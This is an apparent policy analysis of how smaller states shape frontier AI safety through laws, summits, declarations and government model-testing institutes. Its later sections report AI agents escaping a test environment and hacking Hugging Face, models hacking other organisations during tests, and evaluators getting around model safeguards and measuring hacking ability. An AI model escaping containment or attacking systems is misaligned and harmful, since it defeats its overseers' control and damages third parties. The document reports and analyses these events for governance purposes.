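If a country passes a strict law, a foreign developer can comply, sell a different product there, or leave the market. In the simplest case, it complies if its revenue from that market exceeds the cost of doing so.

In an illustrative example, a developer has revenue of $10 billion a year, of which 2%, or $200 million, comes from the country. Obeying a paperwork rule that costs 0.2% of total revenue, or $20 million, is worthwhile because it preserves that $200 million. But if the rule makes the developer change its model or delay a worldwide release, at a cost of 5% of total revenue, or $500 million, the developer would do better to leave the country's market.

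Tailoring makes the choice more complicated. The table adds a guess at what it would cost to satisfy each rule in this country only.

| Illustrative annual cost | Paperwork rule | Rule that changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule worldwide | $20 million | $500 million |
| Follow it in this country only | $10 million | $150 million |
| Leave the country | $200 million | $200 million |

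With these figures, the developer stays in the country under both rules but complies only there. People there get the documents or a modified model, and the product stays the same elsewhere. If a separate version of the model cost $300 million, the developer would leave. A rule can change the model worldwide only if complying costs less than the market is worth and complying everywhere costs less than complying in one country.

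Revenue overstates what a developer loses by leaving, because leaving also saves the cost of serving those customers. On the other hand, the developer gives up future growth and loses the customers to a rival. It may also worry that if it accepts one country's expensive rule, others will adopt the same rule. A bloc that provided 20% of a developer's revenue could impose the $500 million rule and expect the developer to stay. Several smaller states acting together might be able to do the same, which is the main argument for joint bargaining.

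The calculation is least favorable to the countries with the most ambitious bills. Schwab and colleagues note that Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil have drafted demanding duties while countries with larger AI industries prefer voluntary ones, though they don't claim to have established a general pattern. A country that provided 0.1% of the hypothetical developer's revenue, or $10 million, couldn't count on the developer to stay even under the $20 million paperwork rule, unless the developer had already prepared the paperwork for another regulator and could send a copy.

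A fourth option is to stay and ignore the rule. South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 is a thousandth of what the illustrative paperwork would cost, so if fines were all that mattered, the developer would pay them. An order to stop is a more serious threat, but the fine for disobeying it has the same ceiling, so the Act relies heavily on foreign companies wanting to stay on good terms with the South Korean government. Many probably do. The EU's maximum fine for the same developer would be $300 million, enough to make the paperwork worthwhile even without goodwill.

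Brazil's industry critics describe another choice, in which a company moves its training abroad but keeps selling to Brazilians. A government can do little about this if its rule applies to the place of training, but it has a better chance if the rule applies to sales, because the customers stay where they are.

### The dispute over the Brussels Effect

A single strong law could also protect users in other countries if companies found it cheaper to follow one market's rules everywhere. This is the Brussels Effect, named after the EU's record of exporting its product standards. Scholars distinguish a de facto effect, where companies apply the rules worldwide by choice, from a de jure effect, where other governments copy them.

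The AI Act has so far had little effect on other countries' laws. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic think tank CEPA, found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill has since lapsed, and Brazil's is waiting for a vote. Peru already has two AI laws that follow the EU's approach, but analysts say it has little capacity for oversight. Governments that have borrowed from the Act have mostly taken its category of high-risk uses. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside South Korea that had adopted its separate tier for general-purpose models.

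The de facto effect matters more for frontier safety, but experts disagree about it. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, describes two conditions that the legal scholar Anu Bradford sets for the effect. The first is "inelasticity", meaning that producers can't easily move their business away from the regulated market. The second is "non-divisibility", meaning that it is hard or expensive for them to separate what they supply to that market from what they supply elsewhere. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published two years before the AI Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought a de facto effect was particularly likely among large American companies whose systems the Act would class as high-risk.

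Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, doubts that AI meets the second condition. In an April 2026 article that Schwab and colleagues summarize, he compares the AI Act with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and it then made no sense to keep weaker systems for the rest of the world. An AI developer can offer the same trained model everywhere and change only the documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and other countries the minimum. This costs little extra because the expensive part was building the model.

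M. V. Iradukunda took the other side in an October 2025 piece for the ILINA Program, which the same paper summarizes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets out how developers can meet the Act's requirements, and its safety measures apply to the model itself throughout, before anyone builds a product on it. Because making a separate model for each market would cost far too much, these measures become the minimum everywhere for the companies that sign the code.

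Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where mitigating risk may eventually require changes to the model, and says that EU rules could shape practice there if regulators specify them early enough. The two positions therefore differ mainly on how much of what the EU requires will change the model, and the answer probably varies by measure. If a developer tests whether its model can help with biological weapons, the result applies wherever the model is used, whichever regulator required the test. Changes to the training data or the model's behaviour also affect users in every country. But many safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, are separate from the model, and developers could switch them off country by country. They can also delay a release in one region only.

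Iradukunda's position has a weakness unrelated to engineering. The code binds only the companies that sign it, and the EU has recently given up the power to make such a code generally valid. Schwab and colleagues also report Iradukunda's concern that the AI Office lacks the resources for its task, which could leave companies to lead the code's implementation.

If Iradukunda is right, a state outside the EU already benefits from European rules, and a law of its own would add little. Switzerland seems to be counting on this. It has only one instrument in Schwab and colleagues' collection, a gap that their expert reviewer attributed to Swiss reliance on the reach of the EU's Act. If Christoph is right, a country that doesn't ask for the documents won't get them, but asking adds little work because the developer has already written them for Brussels.

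In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) proposes a way for other regulators to use the safety reports that frontier companies prepare under the EU code. He wants the AI Office to require a standard summary giving the model version, how much access the evaluators had, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evaluation was good enough without repeating it. Without a common format, a company might end up preparing five different packages.

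For small states, this is the most realistic version of the case for binding rules. The law would entitle the regulator to see documents the developer has already produced for someone else, and by the arithmetic above, even a very small market might get that much. The drawback is that the EU decides what the documents contain. Christoph also concedes that countries with industrial ambitions in AI may prefer their own framework, even an expensive one, because it builds up local evaluators.

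Bhatti (2026), in *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, objects to exported European rules altogether, arguing that they hold back innovation in poorer countries. Her employer, the Center for Data Innovation, is affiliated with ITIF, so her objection and the criticism of South Korea's law aren't independent opinions. The objection has some force against copying the AI Act wholesale, since that would regulate many kinds of local business, but much less against a duty that applies only to a handful of foreign frontier developers.

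### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues provide the best evidence on how far states have moved toward binding rules. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched twenty jurisdictions for laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills that deal with general-purpose AI. They found 101 documents and coded the relevant sections in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models and verifying claims about them, prohibiting uses or capabilities and monitoring for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. The coding produced 382 provisions and 205 recorded absences, where a completed search had found nothing.

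Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the areas, so most of these governments have thought about the problem. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU accounts for 26 of those, Brazil for 18, Britain for 12 and South Korea for 8, while ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions. Britain's twelve come from two statutes, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none of them puts a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

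Of the 127 binding prohibitions, 90 concern how someone uses AI and only 24 concern what a model can do. Evaluators can test for a capability before release, but a ban on a use can be enforced only after someone has misused the system. The study found no provider outside the EU that is currently legally required to report serious AI incidents. None of the non-bloc states it covered has the kind of law that might have helped Canada before Tumbler Ridge.

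The gap between activity and obligation is widest in evaluation. The researchers found 136 provisions on it, six of them in binding law. They conclude in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. But in their chapter on evaluation, they count Article 30 of South Korea's Act as a binding provision that applies to the model's developer. These statements conflict, so the safer conclusion is that at most one jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. Since South Korea has suspended most enforcement, the difference is small in practice for now.

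There are other reasons for caution about the exact figures. This is a working paper that relies on the researchers' own coding. A language model proposed the codes for most of the records, a researcher checked them against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. Some classifications remain doubtful. For example, the researchers treat a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts as binding, while the reference list calls it soft law. That resolution seems to account for ten of Brazil's eighteen binding provisions, and without them the overall share would be about 20%. The researchers also took their categories partly from the EU AI Act, which they admit helps to explain why the EU scores best, and they left out defence and national security. The main finding still holds, because the number of binding duties on developers outside the EU would be tiny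 on any plausible recount.

A more serious limit is that the study records what texts require and can't show what companies do. Japan is not the only country where companies treat guidance as law. In February 2026 the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued AI guidance that creates no legal duty, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Chile's consumer agency recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI, and an expert reported that those on commercial websites now do, although the industry had resisted at first.

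These regulators succeed because they already have power over the companies they supervise. Of the 55 non-binding provisions that Schwab and colleagues classify as enforceable, 15 are in guidance from financial authorities in the Emirates, South Korea, Britain and Israel. This approach gets results quickly and without a new statute, but it seldom reaches frontier developers, because a financial supervisor can give orders to banks but not to the company whose model they use. Reporting duties also still depend on the old triggers, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported, however dangerous it was.

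Some governments could still make their existing laws more effective by adding one missing element. More than half of the prohibitions in the study, for instance, don't specify who would detect a breach. The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection law, had two such prohibitions on the commercial use of AI from 2023. In 2026 its data protection commissioner added a scheme for accredited outside bodies to certify that companies' systems comply.

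## The case for convening

A government can organize a meeting in months, while writing a law that reaches foreign developers takes years, and most of the governments that have tried are still waiting for a vote. Britain announced the first AI safety summit in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park that November, without a statute or any legal power over the American companies that came. Supporters of convening think governments without frontier developers should do more of it, because a host can influence what other countries discuss, and sometimes what they agree to, for little more than the cost of the event.

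### What a host controls

The country that hosts a summit decides whom to invite. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited China to Bletchley although some members of his own party objected. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of technology, attended, and Courthouse News quoted his call to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither Washington nor Beijing could easily have called that meeting, because the other would have had to attend as its rival's guest.

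A host also sets the agenda. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, as co-chair. Macron called it the AI Action Summit and put investment on the agenda. *Zeci de țări au semnat, la Paris, acordul pentru o inteligență artificială*, by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, reports that 20 companies and start-ups backed a plan there to invest €150 billion in European AI over five years.

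Convening can also give a state a hand in the first draft. Other delegations usually amend a draft instead of replacing it, so whatever it omits tends to stay out. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, helped to write a call for international oversight of AI in September 2026. He preferred a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. But DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays an interview with Politico, reports that he wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN would run it. DCNews takes this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the UN. The published text mentions "an international institution" without specifying who would run it.

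None of this requires an AI industry. Stubb's partner was Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, a country of fewer than six million people with no frontier AI developer.

Meetings can also include companies and governments that would never join a treaty. Companies can't be parties to a treaty between states, but they can sign a declaration. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty but can endorse a communiqué without anyone's approval. A government can also attend without signing anything, as the United States did in Paris in November 2026. Its treasury secretary still heard what the other participants wanted, which he would not have done at a treaty conference that his government had boycotted.

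### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Four countries have hosted the main series of AI summits so far.

| Summit | Countries that signed | United States | China | Britain | What outlived the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | A network of safety institutes, company commitments |
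| Paris, February 2025 | 61 | No | Yes | No | A public-interest AI foundation, a coalition on sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Voluntary projects for sharing AI tools |

Sunak wanted the leading AI countries, including China, to agree that the most capable models could be seriously dangerous, and they did. As Computer Weekly reported, the signatories recognised "substantial risks" from intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes around the time of the meeting.

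South Korea hosted the next summit jointly with Britain and put innovation and inclusiveness on the agenda alongside safety. China took part but didn't sign the ministers' statement. Governments at the summit agreed to link their safety institutes in a network, which they founded that November. Sixteen companies also promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

Macron's priorities in Paris were investment, open technology and AI in the public interest. The 61 signatories called for "open, inclusive and ethical" AI, in Digi24's summary. Britain refused to sign, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at the summit.

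Macron launched a foundation called Current AI there, with $400 million from the French government, philanthropists and companies, to widen access to datasets and pay for open-source tools. Eleven governments support it, including Switzerland's. France also started a coalition on AI's environmental impact. Norway joined because of the technology's energy use, according to *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025), from its Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance. Both projects may do some good, but neither has much to do with the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

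India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in a developing country, and its hosts wanted to talk about access to AI and its use in development. The United States and China both endorsed the summit's declaration, which contained no binding commitments.

### Wider participation, or a lost purpose

One reading of this history is that the summits became more representative. A meeting about rare catastrophes offers little to a government whose citizens can't get computing power, and such governments had asked for more from the beginning. At Bletchley, Wu said that every country has a right to use AI "regardless of size or strength" and that developing countries must share in the benefits. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, published by the Brookings Institution on the day the Paris summit opened, Wyckoff (2025) argues that AI governance should stay spread across many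 bodies and include as many interested parties as it needs to be effective. He particularly wants broader access to the committees that write technical standards, including for people from low- and middle-income countries. On this reading, India's summit was a success because far more countries took part than in Britain's.

The less generous reading is that hosts attracted more signatures by asking for less. The United States refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi a year later, though it had not become more supportive of international regulation. Britain's complaint about the Paris text also suggests that a government concerned about severe risks thought the summits were paying less attention to them. Two months after Paris, safety researchers met in Singapore outside the summit series.

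Both readings fit the evidence, and the host's power over the agenda explains much of the change even if no one lost interest in safety. The summits have no permanent secretariat to keep a subject on the agenda from one year to the next, so Britain could put dangerous models first in 2023, and France and India could put them lower when they hosted. A government that hosts once should therefore expect its influence on the agenda to last about as long as its turn as host, unless it creates a body that continues the work.

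### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. By mid-September, several heads of AI companies were calling for slower development. Støre said that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from within the industry (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

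They launched their appeal on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders in New York. The text, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
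2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

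The signatories did not ask for a slowdown, although Støre came close when he said in the announcement that development must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). They also left the hardest parts for later. They did not create an agency or a testing regime, or specify the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

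Asking companies for "mandatory" testing is awkward, because testing is mandatory only if a government requires it. The EU does, but none of the non-EU signatories that Schwab and colleagues studied does, so several of these leaders were asking companies to accept a duty they had not imposed at home.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, including two from Finland and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. They represent 20 countries and the Commission. Eight of the countries belong to the EU: Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. The other twelve are Norway, Iceland, Moldova, Türkiye, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The group includes American allies and countries that avoid taking sides, as well as both democracies and autocracies.

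Press counts vary. DCNews reported 22 states. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day after the launch, possibly by counting Finland twice. The statement is open to other leaders, but the group doesn't seem to have grown in its first weeks. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still gave the total as 20 countries and the EU in October.

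The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Britain, France, Japan, India, South Korea, Brazil or Switzerland. These countries include every host of the four summits so far and the host of the next one, in Geneva in 2027. The hosts may have wanted to protect their own initiatives, or to remain acceptable to Washington and Beijing as hosts. Either motive would make it harder for convening governments to combine their efforts, because the most experienced ones would have a reason not to sign texts that other governments had initiated.

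Singapore signed even though it wants to work with both great powers. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained that the risks cross borders, so "effective safeguards will require international cooperation". He added that countries must keep looking for practical ways to involve more of the others.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call the same day and repeated its request for an institution, Asianet Newsable (2026) reported. On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body that would oversee containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious security incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. This proposal was narrower, and nothing indicates that the Call prompted it.

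Stubb and Støre timed the launch for three days before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, and Stubb argued that guardrails would serve both the United States and China. But on 20 September, the day before the Call came out, senior American and Chinese officials promised further talks on AI safety, so Norway and Finland can't take credit for that promise.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the whole effort is misdirected. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says that politicians are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on, but that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European AI law and existing laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

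That is a strong objection to the signatures of von der Leyen and the eight EU governments, especially because her technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, as CNA reported. It is weaker against Singapore or Kenya, which can't enforce European or American law and lose little by asking for an institution in the meantime.

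### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. The meeting continued discussions that governments and AI companies had begun at the G7 summit in Évian in June. It ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), whose signatories affirm a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

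Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had already signed the September statement. Ten companies also signed. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The figure of seven in other reports is the number of companies whose executives took part in the meeting. Google and Meta didn't sign, and no Chinese company is on the list.

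The commitments are more specific than those of September. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on the Élysée's communiqué, describes a plan for a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on the existing network of government testing bodies. Evaluators are to look especially at hacking, at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at loss of control. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.

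Developers also promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and set up ways to shut those models down. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

The French presidency presented this as the first declaration to unite companies' commitments behind a coordinated international response. That claim seems overstated, given what sixteen companies had already promised in Seoul.

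The communiqué sets no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026), a Lebanese news site. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc notes that the companies did not agree on shared limits on risk. Without such limits, a company can test its model thoroughly, publish an alarming result and still decide for itself whether to release it.

The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part but did not sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on evaluating risks but stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, also attended. Although Macron did not get an American signature, he brought an American cabinet member and two of the leading American developers into one discussion of shutdown mechanisms, which no law outside the EU has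 done.

### Britain's plans for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed Britain to leading work on a global agreement on AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly in September. At the November meeting he offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions, according to Libnanews' account of Downing Street's statement. He also spoke of AI's promise in treating cancer and dementia, which may appeal to governments that came to New Delhi to hear about AI's benefits.

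The G20 has an advantage as a forum because its members include all of the nine absentees from the September statement named above except Switzerland. Støre told Politico he would be very happy if the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency took up the subject, because both groups are more focused than the UN. As president, Britain will run the meetings, invite additional guests and write the first drafts.

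Britain's absence from the September statement might even help, because Britain can present a new text instead of asking Washington and Beijing to join one they have already declined. Chatham House wants Britain to use its position to coordinate the middle powers. It also reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, is considering legislation to require reports of serious AI incidents. If Britain already required such reports when it hosted, it could draw on that experience to propose a common format.

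The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China can remove any sentence it dislikes, and Trump has already rejected global control of AI. Members are most likely to agree on methods and information, such as how to describe an incident. Such an agreement would be useful, but much less than the institution Stubb and Støre asked for.

### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea have been testing the convening approach in a harder field, military AI, since 2023. Their meetings, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), bring together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to discuss how armed forces should use AI. UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on since 2014 without producing even an agreed definition, so the organisers chose voluntary texts and practical guidance over treaty negotiations.

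More than 60 countries endorsed the outcome of the first meeting, in The Hague, and a similar number endorsed the outcome of the second, in Seoul in 2024. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026), written for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, reports that 85 countries attended the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, and 35 of them signed. The United States had endorsed both earlier texts and China the first, but neither signed in A Coruña.

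Ariga gives two reasons for the decline. Governments fear that accepting limits would put them at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. Some are also unsure how their relations with Washington or Beijing will develop, so they hesitate to endorse principles that might later cause trouble with either. Three years of meetings evidently didn't persuade the United States, the most important participant, to slow down. In 2026 its Department of War adopted a strategy that calls for putting frontier models into military use within 30 days of their public release.

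The organisers had more success at the UN. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had put forward. The resolution is not binding, but it moved the subject from a voluntary conference to a body where every country has a vote.

### Are declarations cheap?

Governments read AI declarations closely and refuse to sign some of them, presumably because they expect others to quote the wording back to them in later negotiations. Critics say that a leader can sign a declaration, enjoy the publicity and change nothing, and the record supports part of this. But if signing had no consequences, 50 governments would have had no reason to hold back in A Coruña, and Britain and the United States would have signed in Paris in 2025.

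The better defence of declarations is that they lay the groundwork for institutions. The network of safety institutes, which grew out of the first two summits, is a fairly clear example. In November 2026 the signatories of the Paris Call chose the network as the basis for a common way of evaluating models. Officials might have set up such bodies anyway, but the summits gave them deadlines and an audience. Chatham House takes a similar view of the September statement, calling it "just a call to action" but suggesting that middle powers may be building the tools and networks they need to coordinate.

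Støre's comparison with the IAEA is less encouraging than it sounds. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in a speech to the UN in December 1953, and it opened less than four years later. But the United States had the world's largest nuclear arsenal and could offer other countries nuclear technology in return for inspections. Norway and Finland can propose an institution, but they cannot make a comparable offer.

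Several events in the next year or two would show whether these declarations are leading to action. A government could propose a General Assembly resolution that opens negotiations on the institution and sets a date for a draft. The G20 could adopt a common format for incident reports with American and Chinese consent. The public repository could open with both favorable and unfavorable results from OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories outside the EU could, with only their own parliaments' approval, pass laws requiring the tests they have asked companies to run. If 2027 mainly produces another statement that AI must remain under human control, the critics will have been right about this round of declarations.

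## The case for supplying technical expertise

The governments and companies that signed the Paris Call want independent experts to evaluate advanced models, but few governments employ people who can do this. Britain has employed them since 2023, and its AI Security Institute has tested many new American models before release, although no law entitles it to see them. Supporters of supplying expertise argue that a state with good testers doesn't need to compel anyone, because developers and other governments will seek them out.

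### Why others want a good tester

A minister whose officials can't test a model knows little more about it than its developer chooses to disclose. A lack of expertise also weakens the other approaches. Regulators enforcing a law that requires risk assessments have to be able to recognise a bad one. If leaders promise to meet when models cross a dangerous threshold, someone must first define the threshold and measure the models against it. Most testing provisions also lack pass marks, which experienced evaluators are best placed to set.

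Developers have reasons to cooperate even if they dislike regulation. Testers find faults that the company's own staff missed. Britain's AI minister said in a parliamentary answer that the British institute's tests have identified a large number of vulnerabilities in leading developers' models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Government testers may also have secret intelligence about weapons and hacking groups that companies lack. And an outside verdict is more convincing to a bank or a foreign government than the developer's own, because a developer may want to exaggerate its model's abilities or play down its dangers.

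A good tester can also influence how others work. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's evaluation tools, and that other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

### How the British institute works

The AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The institute reported that by February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and hired 23 researchers since the previous October. Its success in recruiting is more surprising because it pays less than private companies do.

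The autumn 2026 Budget gave the British institute another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* by techUK, a trade association that had lobbied for the increase. That is more than four times the C$50 million for Canada's institute, though the two sums may cover different periods. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV Profit, calls the British institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

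An evaluation begins when a developer voluntarily agrees to give the institute access to a model before release. Little is public about the terms of these agreements. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Early access matters because a developer can still change an unfinished model.

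The institute then tests for severe harms. When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, the responsible minister explained in UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* that it would focus on "the most serious risks posed by the technology", not on bias or freedom of speech. Its evaluators measure dangerous abilities such as hacking, try to get around a model's safeguards, and study whether models might evade human control. They report their findings to the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risks. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British companies on how to prepare.

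Some test results become public, but the government decides how much to say about the rest. In January 2026 an MP noted that Google DeepMind had let the institute test Gemini 3 before launch, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". If the institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether the model passed, failed or was never submitted for testing.

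The developer alone decides whether to release the model. In June a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, including some that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have statutory power to delay or prevent a launch. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks in their sectors. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that no tester had found a universal method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and that narrower methods probably exist for every model on the market. Both accounts may be accurate, in which case the dispute is over how much risk is acceptable, which Anthropic decided when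 it released the models.

Testing before release also misses harms that testers aren't looking for. In May the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's work had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*). This is a fair criticism of relying on the institute for online safety in general, but a less fair one of the institute itself, whose remit is mainly national security.

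### The Mythos evaluations

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it could find undiscovered flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other unnamed organisations. The American government and the British institute also had access. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes how most other governments and central banks had to judge the threat to their own systems without being able to examine the model.

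The institute published its results that month. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, points out that the institute had run the same kinds of hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier systems. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

A harder test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network. The AI Security Institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off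 alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but did not conclude that it could break into well-defended ones.

In May the institute reported on a newer version of the same model, which finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes roughly a quarter of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

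The change of version also matters because the institute's first results seem to have understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic's partners were using. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that the earlier version performed much like OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the one the partners received was much stronger. Even a tester with highly skilled staff can evaluate only the version that the company supplies.

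The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the trend. The institute acknowledged that its test had become too easy to measure the best models, since only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos solved all six every time.

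Some of this caution disappeared when ministers used the results. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, told an audience of defence experts on 28 April that the institute had "tested and verified" Anthropic's claims that Mythos could discover new vulnerabilities. The published tests used practice systems, and the institute listed work on real-world systems as still to be done. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) also said that the capabilities of AI models in general were doubling every four months instead of every eight. Those figures are close to the institute's estimates, but the estimates were for cyber tasks and came with qualifications.

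Kendall told reporters that many other countries were "extremely interested in working with us" to learn from the British institute's experience, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She had an obvious interest in saying so and did not name the countries. But Australia's institute signed an agreement with the British one in May to share research findings, which suggests that at least some of the interest was real.

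The institute's own government relies on it too. In late November its directors wrote to Prime Minister Burnham about the growing risks, and he asked them to publish the letter. He then said that the institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain therefore draws on its testing when it convenes other states, since Burnham can give the G20 a draft by people who have examined the models.

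### Smaller institutes, narrower specialities

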